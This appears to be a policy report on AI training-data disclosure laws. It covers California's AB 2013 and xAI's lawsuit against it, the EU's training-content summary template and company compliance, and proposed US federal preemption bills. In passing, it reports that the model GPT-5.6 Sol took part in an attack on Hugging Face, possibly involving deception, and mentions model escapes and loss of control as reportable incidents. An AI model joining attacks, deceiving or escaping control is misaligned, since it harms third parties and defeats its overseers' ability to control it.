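A safety researcher would want to know whether a model had learned from detailed papers on dangerous viruses, and whether the developer had tried to filter them out. They would also want to know whether the training data included questions from the tests used to measure the model, since a model that has seen the answers can get a misleadingly high score. So far, OpenAI has addressed data cleaning in a single sentence, writing only that it uses "a variety of techniques to process our datasets" to improve performance and accuracy. The act doesn't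 clearly require more. Johnston criticises it for requiring dates of first use while ignoring dangerous material, test questions and the details of filtering. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* suggests that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It adds that without data transparency, outsiders can't tell whether a company has done so. If that is right, data cleaning is the act's most useful disclosure topic for safety.

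### xAI's trade-secret claim

xAI, now part of SpaceX, filed its case in a federal court in California on 29 December 2025. It asked Judge Jesus Bernal for a preliminary injunction, an order stopping the state from enforcing the law until the case ends. He refused on 4 March 2026.

The company's first argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can extend to trade secrets. A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because competitors don't have it. An owner who has to publish it permanently loses that value.

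In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI contends that models are only as good as their data and that developers compete to find sources their rivals aren't using. For example, xAI claims in its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, that if OpenAI discovered xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire the same one.

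xAI says the loss could be either a *per se* taking or a regulatory taking. In a *per se* taking, such as a seizure of land, the government appropriates property and must pay compensation however small the damage. For a regulatory taking, a court weighs the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. xAI says California had protected these secrets until recently, which helps its argument about expectations.

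xAI's motion cites one precedent that may hurt the state's case. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them. A list of named datasets would resemble a list of ingredients. But the court's circuit doesn't include California, so its decision doesn't bind judges there.

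Judge Bernal objected to xAI's evidence but did not reject the idea that a disclosure law could take a trade secret. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he wrote that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. According to Law360, he found that xAI had not shown the law would affect its trade secrets.

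xAI could have offered better evidence by confidentially describing one dataset to the judge, including what it cost, who could see it and why no competitor had it. It would then have had to explain why a high-level summary must reveal that dataset, which is the hardest step because a company that can comply by writing "licensed data" has lost no secret. xAI has already posted a summary. If that summary is adequate and reveals no secrets, the takings claim is weak, but if xAI says the act requires more, it comes close to admitting that it hasn't complied.

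### The compelled-speech claim

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. How strictly a court examines a disclosure law depends on the kind of speech the law requires. Courts allow more regulation of commercial speech, which usually means advertising and other statements connected with a sale. Much of the dispute is therefore about which of three tests applies.

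| Test | What the state must show | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | xAI |
| *Central Hudson* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| *Zauderer* | The law requires only factual, uncontroversial information, is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome | The law's supporters on appeal |

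xAI argues that AB 2013 discriminates by content and viewpoint. It says California wants to influence what its models say by exposing the data behind them, and quotes a complaint about data full of "implicit and explicit biases". The judge found that this phrase came from the California Labor Federation, which had supported the bill, and that nothing in the act suggests a plan to influence what models produce. His order appears at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

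He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they tell potential customers about a product, even though they don't offer anything for sale. He reasoned that a customer might want to know whether a developer had used certain medical or scientific data, which is not a political question. Some people might avoid a model because they thought its data were politically biased, but they are entitled to choose on that basis.

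He then applied *Central Hudson*. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, which would have satisfied *Zauderer*, but noted that the Supreme Court has made limited use of *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. xAI claimed the information had no evident value to consumers, but the judge said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use it.

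The judge accepted, however, that later evidence might show that the summaries have limited use for consumers or that the act demands more than it needs to. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on this claim, though not that it was likely to. xAI could cite its competitors' vague summaries as evidence that the act does not directly advance any substantial interest. California would presumably reply that poor compliance is a reason to enforce the act.

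### The vagueness claim

The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process means that a law must give people fair notice of what it requires. In its complaint, xAI objects that AB 2013 doesn't define "high-level summary", "dataset" or "data point", and that its list of topics is expressly incomplete. The company asks, for example, whether naming the internet as a source would be enough. xAI argues that companies that can't tell how much to reveal will reveal too much to avoid breaking the law.

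The companies' behaviour so far suggests the opposite, since they have responded to the doubt by disclosing very little. Judge Bernal also found the argument unpersuasive on the evidence before him. He noted that a precise list follows the phrase "high-level summary" and that xAI itself used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. Earlier decisions had upheld laws that listed no factors, so a partial list was probably clear enough.

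He left unanswered two questions that matter to the cooking website. The first is how data for "training" differs from data for "development", which requires evidence about what legislators meant and how the industry uses the words. The second is whether a developer must describe the data behind a system it has licensed from someone else. He did not decide that because xAI had not claimed to have such a system.

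### What the refusal decided

To get the injunction, xAI had to show that it would probably win. The judge decided only that xAI had not shown this, so the law stays in force while the case continues. Loring (2026), a lawyer at Jones Walker, stresses that the court did not endorse the law's constitutionality. xAI can still collect evidence and win on any of its three claims at the end of the case.

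The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 17 March. Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* that the company called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief in May. California responded on 15 July, and supporters of the law filed their briefs a week later. CAIDP expected a decision before the end of 2026. As far as the coverage shows, the court has not yet ruled.

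The judges could keep the law in force and still change the reasoning. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, wants them to apply *Zauderer* instead of *Central Hudson*. The group relies partly on the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision upholding an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report information about their prices. That precedent may not be secure, because an application concerning it was pending at the Supreme Court when the group filed. The group says two older Ninth Circuit decisions support the same result.

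xAI's best case on the other side is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), where the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that those reports required companies to reveal opinions on politically charged subjects, whereas AB 2013 requires facts about a product. This distinction works well for the size and age of a dataset. xAI focuses on the topics that ask for an "intended purpose", which come closer to opinion, but explaining why a company removed duplicate web pages is hardly a political statement.

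If the court applied strict scrutiny, other laws could be at risk. Legal experts told Transformer (*The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*) that a broad ruling might invalidate other AI disclosure laws, which could include those requiring published safety frameworks.

### How much detail is enough

California's lawyers benefit from how little the act requires, because xAI has little to complain about if a summary can be vague enough to protect every secret. But readers learn very little from such a summary, and requiring a detailed, useful one would give xAI a much better case. Three possible answers to the question about sources illustrate the problem.

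| The developer's answer | What a novelist learns | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages and licensed data | Nothing about her book | Nothing new |
| Web pages, 30 news archives and about 5 million books, most of them scanned | Her book may well be included | The approximate mix |
| Every dataset by name, with its size | She can probably check | Which datasets to buy |

The middle answer would help most readers and burden the developer relatively little, but the act doesn't clearly require it. A company facing copyright lawsuits also has a strong reason, unrelated to trade secrets, not to volunteer it. Any developer that describes the books it trained on more precisely might help more authors sue, and Anthropic has already faced a $1.5 billion settlement over its training data.

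Supporters of the law compare the summaries to the ingredient list on a packet of food. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says developers need to explain only what kinds of data they used and where the data came from, without handing over datasets, algorithms or source code. Companies write the summaries in their own words and can add context. According to the group's brief, xAI's lawyers also compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, while arguing that the data were a trade secret. The group doubts xAI's claim that the law threatens it with economic devastation, since the company was recently valued at $250 billion and remains in business after posting its summary.

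The comparison with food supports the middle answer. A food label names the main ingredients without revealing the recipe, and manufacturers can often list flavourings under a general term. The comparison may fail when the ingredients themselves are the secret, as the companies in the Massachusetts tobacco case persuaded a court they were. An unusual dataset might be as valuable to an AI developer as an unusual additive was to a cigarette company.

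The law's defenders also promise more than the summaries have delivered. The brief says that the disclosures will help parents check whether a chatbot's developer used datasets known to contain child sexual abuse images, and help businesses judge their legal risk. A hospital or a financial adviser may well need to know what data a model was trained on. But the act doesn't list abuse images among the topics a summary must cover, so a parent could check for them only if companies named their datasets. To show these benefits, the brief has to read the act as requiring more detail than it does when defending the burden on companies.

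Other supporters reply that companies should not make this choice alone. Lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute argue in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* notes that food, drug and car manufacturers fought disclosure laws that later made their products safer. Those examples are good evidence that industries exaggerate the harm of disclosure, but weaker evidence for AB 2013, because a nutrition label gives exact quantities in a standard format that shoppers can compare.

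Oregon's drug-price law offers another way to reduce the conflict. Manufacturers report to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a confidential trade secret. AB 2013 requires companies to post their summaries but doesn't require them to send the state anything, so officials see no more than the public does. California could instead collect detailed lists of datasets and publish a shorter version.

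If the Attorney General sued a developer for posting too little about its training data, he would have to specify which details were missing. The developer could then tell the court which secret those details would expose. Judge Bernal found that kind of evidence lacking in xAI's case.

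## The EU's public summary of training data

The European Union has tried to specify in advance how much detail a training-data summary needs, which AB 2013 leaves open. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template that providers must fill in and the reasons for it. The AI Office checks the completed summary, and an incomplete one can lead to the same fines as a breach of the Act's safety duties.

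### Which models need a summary

Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of Article 53's requirements, but they must still publish a summary of the training data. A small model that anyone can download therefore needs a summary, just as ChatGPT's models do.

A company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough can become the provider of the new version. It then names the original model and describes only the data it used for the modification. California left unclear what the cooking website that fine-tuned a model on its own recipes would have to describe. In the EU, the website would have to describe at most those recipes.

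Providers must publish a summary by the day of release for any model that has reached the EU market since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. If these providers can't recover some of the information despite their best efforts, or if recovering it would be a disproportionate burden, they may leave gaps but must state and justify them. A provider that trains a model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it materially.

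### What the template requires

The first part identifies the provider, the model and the model's EU release date. It also covers the languages in the data, when data was last collected and the amount of each type of data. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The largest dataset in the middle band can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

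The second part covers where the data came from. How much a company has to disclose depends on the source.

| Source | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset, with a link; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
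| Web pages it crawled | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour; the collection period; the kinds of site; a list of the largest domains |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The names of any models on the market that generated the data, and information about other models it used |
| Anything else | A description, for example of books it scanned |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the company used. This cutoff can leave out datasets that matter a great deal to authors. If a company used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the cutoff would be 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 novels, at about 130,000 tokens each, would come to 26 billion tokens, or 0.26% of the total, so the company wouldn't have to name it.

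The third part covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The company must describe in general terms how it kept out or removed material such as child sexual abuse images, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. It might mention lists of blocked websites, keyword filters or software that classifies images. It doesn't have to disclose how much it found or removed.

### A crawl of 100,000 domains

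The list of websites is the most revealing part of the template. A company must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped for training, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

A large company that has collected text from 100,000 domains would list 10,000 of them. A small firm with the same data would list only 1,000, because 5% would be 5,000 domains, which is over the limit of 1,000. The 5% rule matters only to small firms that crawl fewer than 20,000 domains.

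| Invented website | Rank by amount of text | Large company's list | Small firm's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 60 | Listed | Listed |
| Regional newspaper | 4,200 | Listed | Not listed |
| Novelist's own site | 61,000 | Not listed | Not listed |

Sites with more text rank higher, whatever the text's value. A magazine with 3,000 poems might rank below a forum where people discuss car repairs. The template also requires only the main domain, such as example.com, so if a large platform hosts a writer's blog, the list would include the platform but not the blog.

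MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule. The rule most naturally means a tenth of all the domains, as in the table. The rule for small firms supports this reading, since a cap of 1,000 domains makes sense only if the percentages refer to domains as well. But a company might instead list the largest sites until they accounted for a tenth of the content. If the 40 biggest sites held that much, its list would have 40 names instead of 10,000.

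The list of sites covers only pages that the company crawled or had someone else crawl for it. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, which counts as a public dataset. A company that took all its web text from Common Crawl would therefore have to name the archive but none of the millions of sites in it.

### Copyright opt-outs and the Code of Practice

EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. According to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025), lawyers widely regard the exception as covering AI training. Rights holders can opt out, and a developer then needs their permission. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to detect and respect these opt-outs.

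The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice sets out what such a policy should involve. Companies that sign it commit to:

- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and follow it;
- avoid bypassing paywalls and other technical protections when they crawl the web, and exclude sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers;
- obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers what they may collect, and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs;
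- take steps to stop their models from producing infringing copies of the works they learned from;
- give rights holders a contact point and deal with their complaints.

Robots.txt works reasonably well for a newspaper that publishes on its own site, but it does little for a novelist, because copies of her book may be on sites whose robots.txt files she can't edit.

The summary should help outsiders check whether a company kept these commitments. A newspaper that found its domain on the list could compare the collection period with the date it first blocked the crawler. It could then complain to the company, try mediation or go to court. The Commission also expects the summary to help people exercise their data-protection rights, researchers study a model's limits, and businesses judge how diverse its training data are.

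A recent case shows why rights holders need this evidence. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles, and a court there referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the judges but doesn't bind them, Szpunar considered the questions about training inadmissible because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He still considered training, and concluded that it involves copying protected works.

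A complete domain list might have filled that gap if the publisher's site was large enough. It would not have helped with the questions Szpunar did consider relevant, which were about articles the chatbot looks up when answering a user. The template's compulsory sections cover only data a model learns from.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's EU release. It is seven pages long and follows the template's layout. OpenAI ticked the highest band for all four types of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video.

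OpenAI named no domains in the field for the most relevant domain names. It wrote that they "include academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", along with legal resources, document-sharing services and several other kinds of site. This description does not seem to satisfy the template, which tells companies to provide a list and gives "example.com" as the format. OpenAI might cite the Commission's notice, which refers to a list "in a summarised narrative form".

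Common Crawl is the only dataset OpenAI named. The template has "Yes" and "No" boxes for whether the company has licensed content from rights holders, and OpenAI added a third, "Other". It explained that its partnerships may include access to non-public archives and the right to show partners' content to users.

Some of OpenAI's answers are more useful. It named its crawler, GPTBot, and wrote that the crawler is designed to obey robots.txt and not to bypass paywalls. It used a US government list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which sites to exclude. It named the earlier models that generated synthetic data, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but not the third-party models it also used to generate such data. On illegal content, it wrote only that its measures "may include" filters, keyword rules and similar tools, which doesn't confirm that it used any of them.

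The collection period runs from about March 2013 to May 2026. A newspaper that blocked GPTBot in 2024 couldn't tell from those dates whether OpenAI had collected its articles before or after the block. The starting date is also odd, because it is more than two years before the company was founded, and OpenAI's Californian summary dates the start of its data collection to about 2018. OpenAI may be counting older pages that someone else gathered on its behalf, but the summary doesn't explain the discrepancy.

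Reading several of OpenAI's summaries reveals little more than reading one. *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes private datasets in the same words as the GPT-6 Astra summary, apart from the model's name.

### How many companies have complied

For most of the first year, the leading companies published nothing in the required form. In late 2025, OpenAI, Google and Mistral instead included short passages in their model documentation, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

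Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for all available summaries and by January 2026 had found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each document on 242 points, giving more weight to the important fields, and calculated separate scores for transparency and for usefulness to people with rights to enforce.

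Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Its document lacked the section on user data, and the answer to whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data was that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information.

Since then many more companies have published summaries. In early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that continues the study, listed 80 summaries from 28 providers and had graded 64 of them. It listed another 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it had found none, including 14 from Google. IBM, Writer, Almawave and ServiceNow had models on that list and had no summary for any model.

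| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

The count of missing summaries is preliminary and may be too high, because one summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for each. OpenAI wrote that its disclosures for GPT-6 Astra also apply to later releases of that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, is listed as lacking a summary, while the related model GPT-5.6 Luna has one.

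The grades measure only how well a company filled in the form, because the researchers had no access to the data to check whether the answers were true. Bria AI, which makes image models, earned an A for usefulness in the original study partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. One person assigned each score, and a second checked it instead of scoring separately.

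In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small open-source teams could complete the form, well-funded companies could too. Their argument is convincing about the workload, but a small team that trained on public datasets has less to lose by naming them than a company facing copyright lawsuits.

The AI Office had no formal powers before August 2026, which probably explains much of the delay. That month it sent its first formal requests, which included questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Euractiv reported that the Commission had approached developers that had not published the template or had not answered earlier informal questions. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, according to Mätzler. It has not yet publicly decided whether a summary without domain names is acceptable.

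### Complaints from rights holders and developers

Rights holders object that even a complete summary doesn't identify individual works. The novelist could learn that a company had scraped a document-sharing site, but not whether her book was among the documents. The European Commission replies that the Act requires only a summary, which the Act's preamble says should be "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". On that view, the Commission can't legally demand a list of works. The AI Office also won't check whether a company used a particular work.

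As a partial remedy, the Commission recommends that companies answer requests about sites that aren't on their lists. A rights holder could name a domain and ask whether the company had scraped protected content from it for training. Answering is voluntary, and the GPT-6 Astra summary doesn't mention such a service. A compulsory version would help small publishers most, since their sites are the least likely to be listed. It would also reveal less to rivals than a published list, if people could ask only about their own sites.

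Developers have the opposite complaint. They worry, as xAI does in California, that rivals would learn which sources they had found worth using. When EU lawmakers passed the AI Act, Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The Commission says it weighed this concern when it decided how much detail to require for each source. Companies don't have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their data, the names of their licensing partners or any private dataset that isn't publicly known.

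These limits protect the information that rivals would find hardest to get another way. The case for hiding the largest domains is weaker. Website owners can often see in their own records that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, has visited, and competitors run similar crawlers over the same public web. Neither group can see which pages the company kept after filtering, but a list of domain names would reveal only a little about that.

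The protection for licensed data also covers licences from collecting societies and content aggregators, which act for many authors at once. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about a licence because they are parties to it, but an author whose work was part of such a deal might not know, and she couldn't find out from the summary.

Some critics think the Commission conceded too much. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own version of the template, wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission settled for broad ranges. Maynard found in *Grok 4.5 AI Act training data* that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro fall in the top range for text, along with an open model that has only three billion parameters.

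In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that more detail about the contents of training data would be enough. He wants companies to explain how and why they chose their data, including how their crawlers select pages, because those choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sources. That would help researchers who study bias, but a novelist deciding whether to sue mainly needs to know whether the company used her book.

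### What the EU summary adds to California's

Both laws require companies to disclose the sources and approximate size of their training data. The European template requires more detail on most of what a rights holder would want to know.

| Subject | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Sources or owners, with no clear duty to name them | Names of large public datasets |
| Websites | No list required | Top 10% of crawled domains |
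| Copyright | Whether the data include protected material | How the company respected opt-outs |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any | Which marketed models generated it |
| Illegal content | Not a separate topic | How the company avoided or removed it |
| Personal information | Whether the data include any | No direct question, except about user data |
| First use of the data | Date required | Not required |

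AB 2013 is therefore better on two points, and it covers small models that the EU doesn't count as general-purpose. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests that a Californian summary may still give an illustrator a source and a collection period to investigate.

OpenAI has published both kinds of summary. Unlike the Californian one, the European one covers a particular model and names a dataset, Common Crawl. It also names the crawler, GPTBot, and three of the models that produced synthetic data. A publisher can therefore block GPTBot and check whether its pages are in Common Crawl's public archive. The summary omits the list of domains, which would have told the publisher far more. Because the EU template explicitly requires that list, the AI Office can order OpenAI to supply it without first arguing about what "high-level" means.

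## US federal proposals and state law

California, New York and Illinois can regulate AI developers only as far as federal law allows. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all.

Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days and didn't address state law. A company could meet both that deadline and New York's 72-hour one, so both would normally apply, and the federal rule would set only a minimum standard. If Congress also barred states from making their own reporting rules, New York could no longer enforce its shorter deadline, and developers there would have 15 days to report.

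### From the moratorium to the executive orders

In 2025 Congress considered blocking state AI rules without replacing them with federal safety duties. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state laws that restricted or regulated AI models and systems. Negotiators cut it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The moratorium would probably have blocked AB 2013, as well as SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed that September.

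President Trump revived the idea in November 2025 by calling for "one Federal Standard". A month later he signed an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, Trump also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous, and asked officials to draft legislation.

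The administration needed legislation because a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Without a federal AI statute, government lawyers would have to rely on other arguments, for example that a state law burdens trade between states. States continued to legislate after the order, with Governor Hochul signing New York's RAISE Act eight days later and Illinois legislators passing their audit law the following May.

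Trump signed another order, this one setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Days later, on 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the next bill (Roll Call, 2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her that a bill was needed.

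### What the Great American AI Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) borrows heavily from SB 53. Large frontier developers, with the same $500 million revenue threshold, would have to publish and follow a safety framework covering much the same ten topics. Smaller frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents only if they had more than $50 million in revenue.

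The Secretary of Commerce could set minimum standards for these documents and make rules on how companies assess catastrophic risk. No California agency has that power. A framework that committed a company only to "suitable testing for biological risks" might therefore satisfy SB 53 but break a federal rule.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate models and write voluntary guidelines, but developers would not have to give the government a model to test before release. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by CAISI to audit it every six months.

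These auditors would check whether a company had complied with its framework, as in Illinois, and also whether the framework was good enough. In the earlier example of a virus test with only textbook questions, an Illinois auditor could report substantial compliance, but a federal auditor would also have to consider whether the test could detect the danger.

Under the draft, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Read literally, this standard could be very permissive. If a model had expected benefits of $50 billion and a 2% chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $20 billion and the model would pass. The people who bore the risk might also receive little of the benefit.

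Companies would still choose and pay their auditors, but CAISI could order an extra audit to reproduce earlier findings, much like the repeat measurements in the Gujarat experiment. CAISI would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified failed to meet the standard. Auditors would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. This immunity may attract more firms to a small market, but it removes one reason for auditors to be careful.

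The draft defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do in most respects. It counts loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, and it also counts a failure of the model's safeguards. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face attack regardless of whether deception was involved or how great the risk was. The deadline would have been 15 days from discovery, as in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million.

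#### A gap of up to a year

The ban on state laws would take effect as soon as the draft became law, but most of the federal duties would start later. If Congress had passed it on 1 March 2027, the dates would be as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | States can no longer enforce their rules on model development |
| By 28 August 2027 | CAISI opens a channel for incident reports |
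| By 1 March 2028 | Companies publish federal safety frameworks and hire auditors |
| 1 March 2030 | The federal duties and the ban on state laws both expire |

For up to a year, a company could break its published framework without violating SB 53 or the new federal duty to follow one. The frameworks would then bind companies for only two years unless Congress renewed the law.

### Which state rules would survive the draft

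The draft would bar states from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development covers what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws, as well as rules on activities "upon or after" deployment.

SB 53's safety frameworks would almost certainly not survive as state law. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois as laws the draft would "federalize". California might try to keep its transparency reports, which are due when a model is released, and its summaries of risks from internal use. The preemption section defines deployment as making a model "available for use", without requiring that the user be outside the company, so the state could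 argue that a model is deployed once the company's own staff are using it.

A federal audit would replace the Illinois one. CAISI could see the unredacted report, to which Illinois officials have no stated right. The public would get less than under Illinois law, because nobody would have to publish a redacted version and the reports would be exempt from federal public records law.

Some state incident-reporting rules might survive. A duty to report an escape during testing regulates development, whereas a duty to report an accident with a released model seems more to regulate deployment. The sponsors clearly expect federal reporting to replace both. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue over violations, but California's Office of Emergency Services would have no such right.

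California's lawsuit against OpenAI could continue, since it relies on laws that apply to every kind of company.

### Why training-data summaries are a different case

A developer can comply with AB 2013 without changing its training methods or datasets, and the duty arises only when it offers a system to the public. California could therefore describe AB 2013 as a rule about "offering" an AI product, which the draft expressly preserves. The counterargument is that nearly everything in the summary AB 2013 requires concerns choices the developer made before release, and the developer has to keep records during training to write it.

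Trahan's office takes the second view and lists AB 2013 among the laws the draft would displace. It objects that AB 2013 has no size threshold and so burdens start-ups and open-source developers. It says the draft would "concentrate transparency reporting at the frontier level". But the draft doesn't require even the largest companies to mention training data in their transparency reports. The nearest substitute is a voluntary documentation template, which may include the cutoff date of a model's training data. The draft would therefore move SB 53's duties into federal law but drop AB 2013's.

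Senator Peter Welch reintroduced the Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act in July 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that the developer had used their work. If the developer refused to comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. A novelist could use the subpoena to find out whether a developer had used her book, which neither AB 2013 nor the EU's summary guarantees. The bill would do little for safety researchers, who usually own none of the data.

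### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It sorts developers by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
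| Check of compliance | Every six months, by a licensed organization | Every year, by a third party |
| Check of whether safeguards are adequate | Every six months, for the same developers | At least every six months, for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
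| Power to suspend a model | None | Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Preemption expires | After three years | Never |

The yearly audit closely follows the Illinois version, and the 72-hour deadline matches New York's. Companies would have to publish redacted versions of both kinds of audit report, which fixes one weakness of the June draft. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend the duties to smaller models that later proved dangerous.

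A new emergency power would let the Secretary suspend a model's training, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable 90-day periods on a full finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. Companies could ask for a hearing within the department and challenge a final order in court.

The new bill would displace state laws on catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office identifies SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. But the text bars only laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and "new" could mean obligations that states create after the bill passes. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says it would take precedence over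 new state laws. If a court read "new" that way, the three existing laws might survive.

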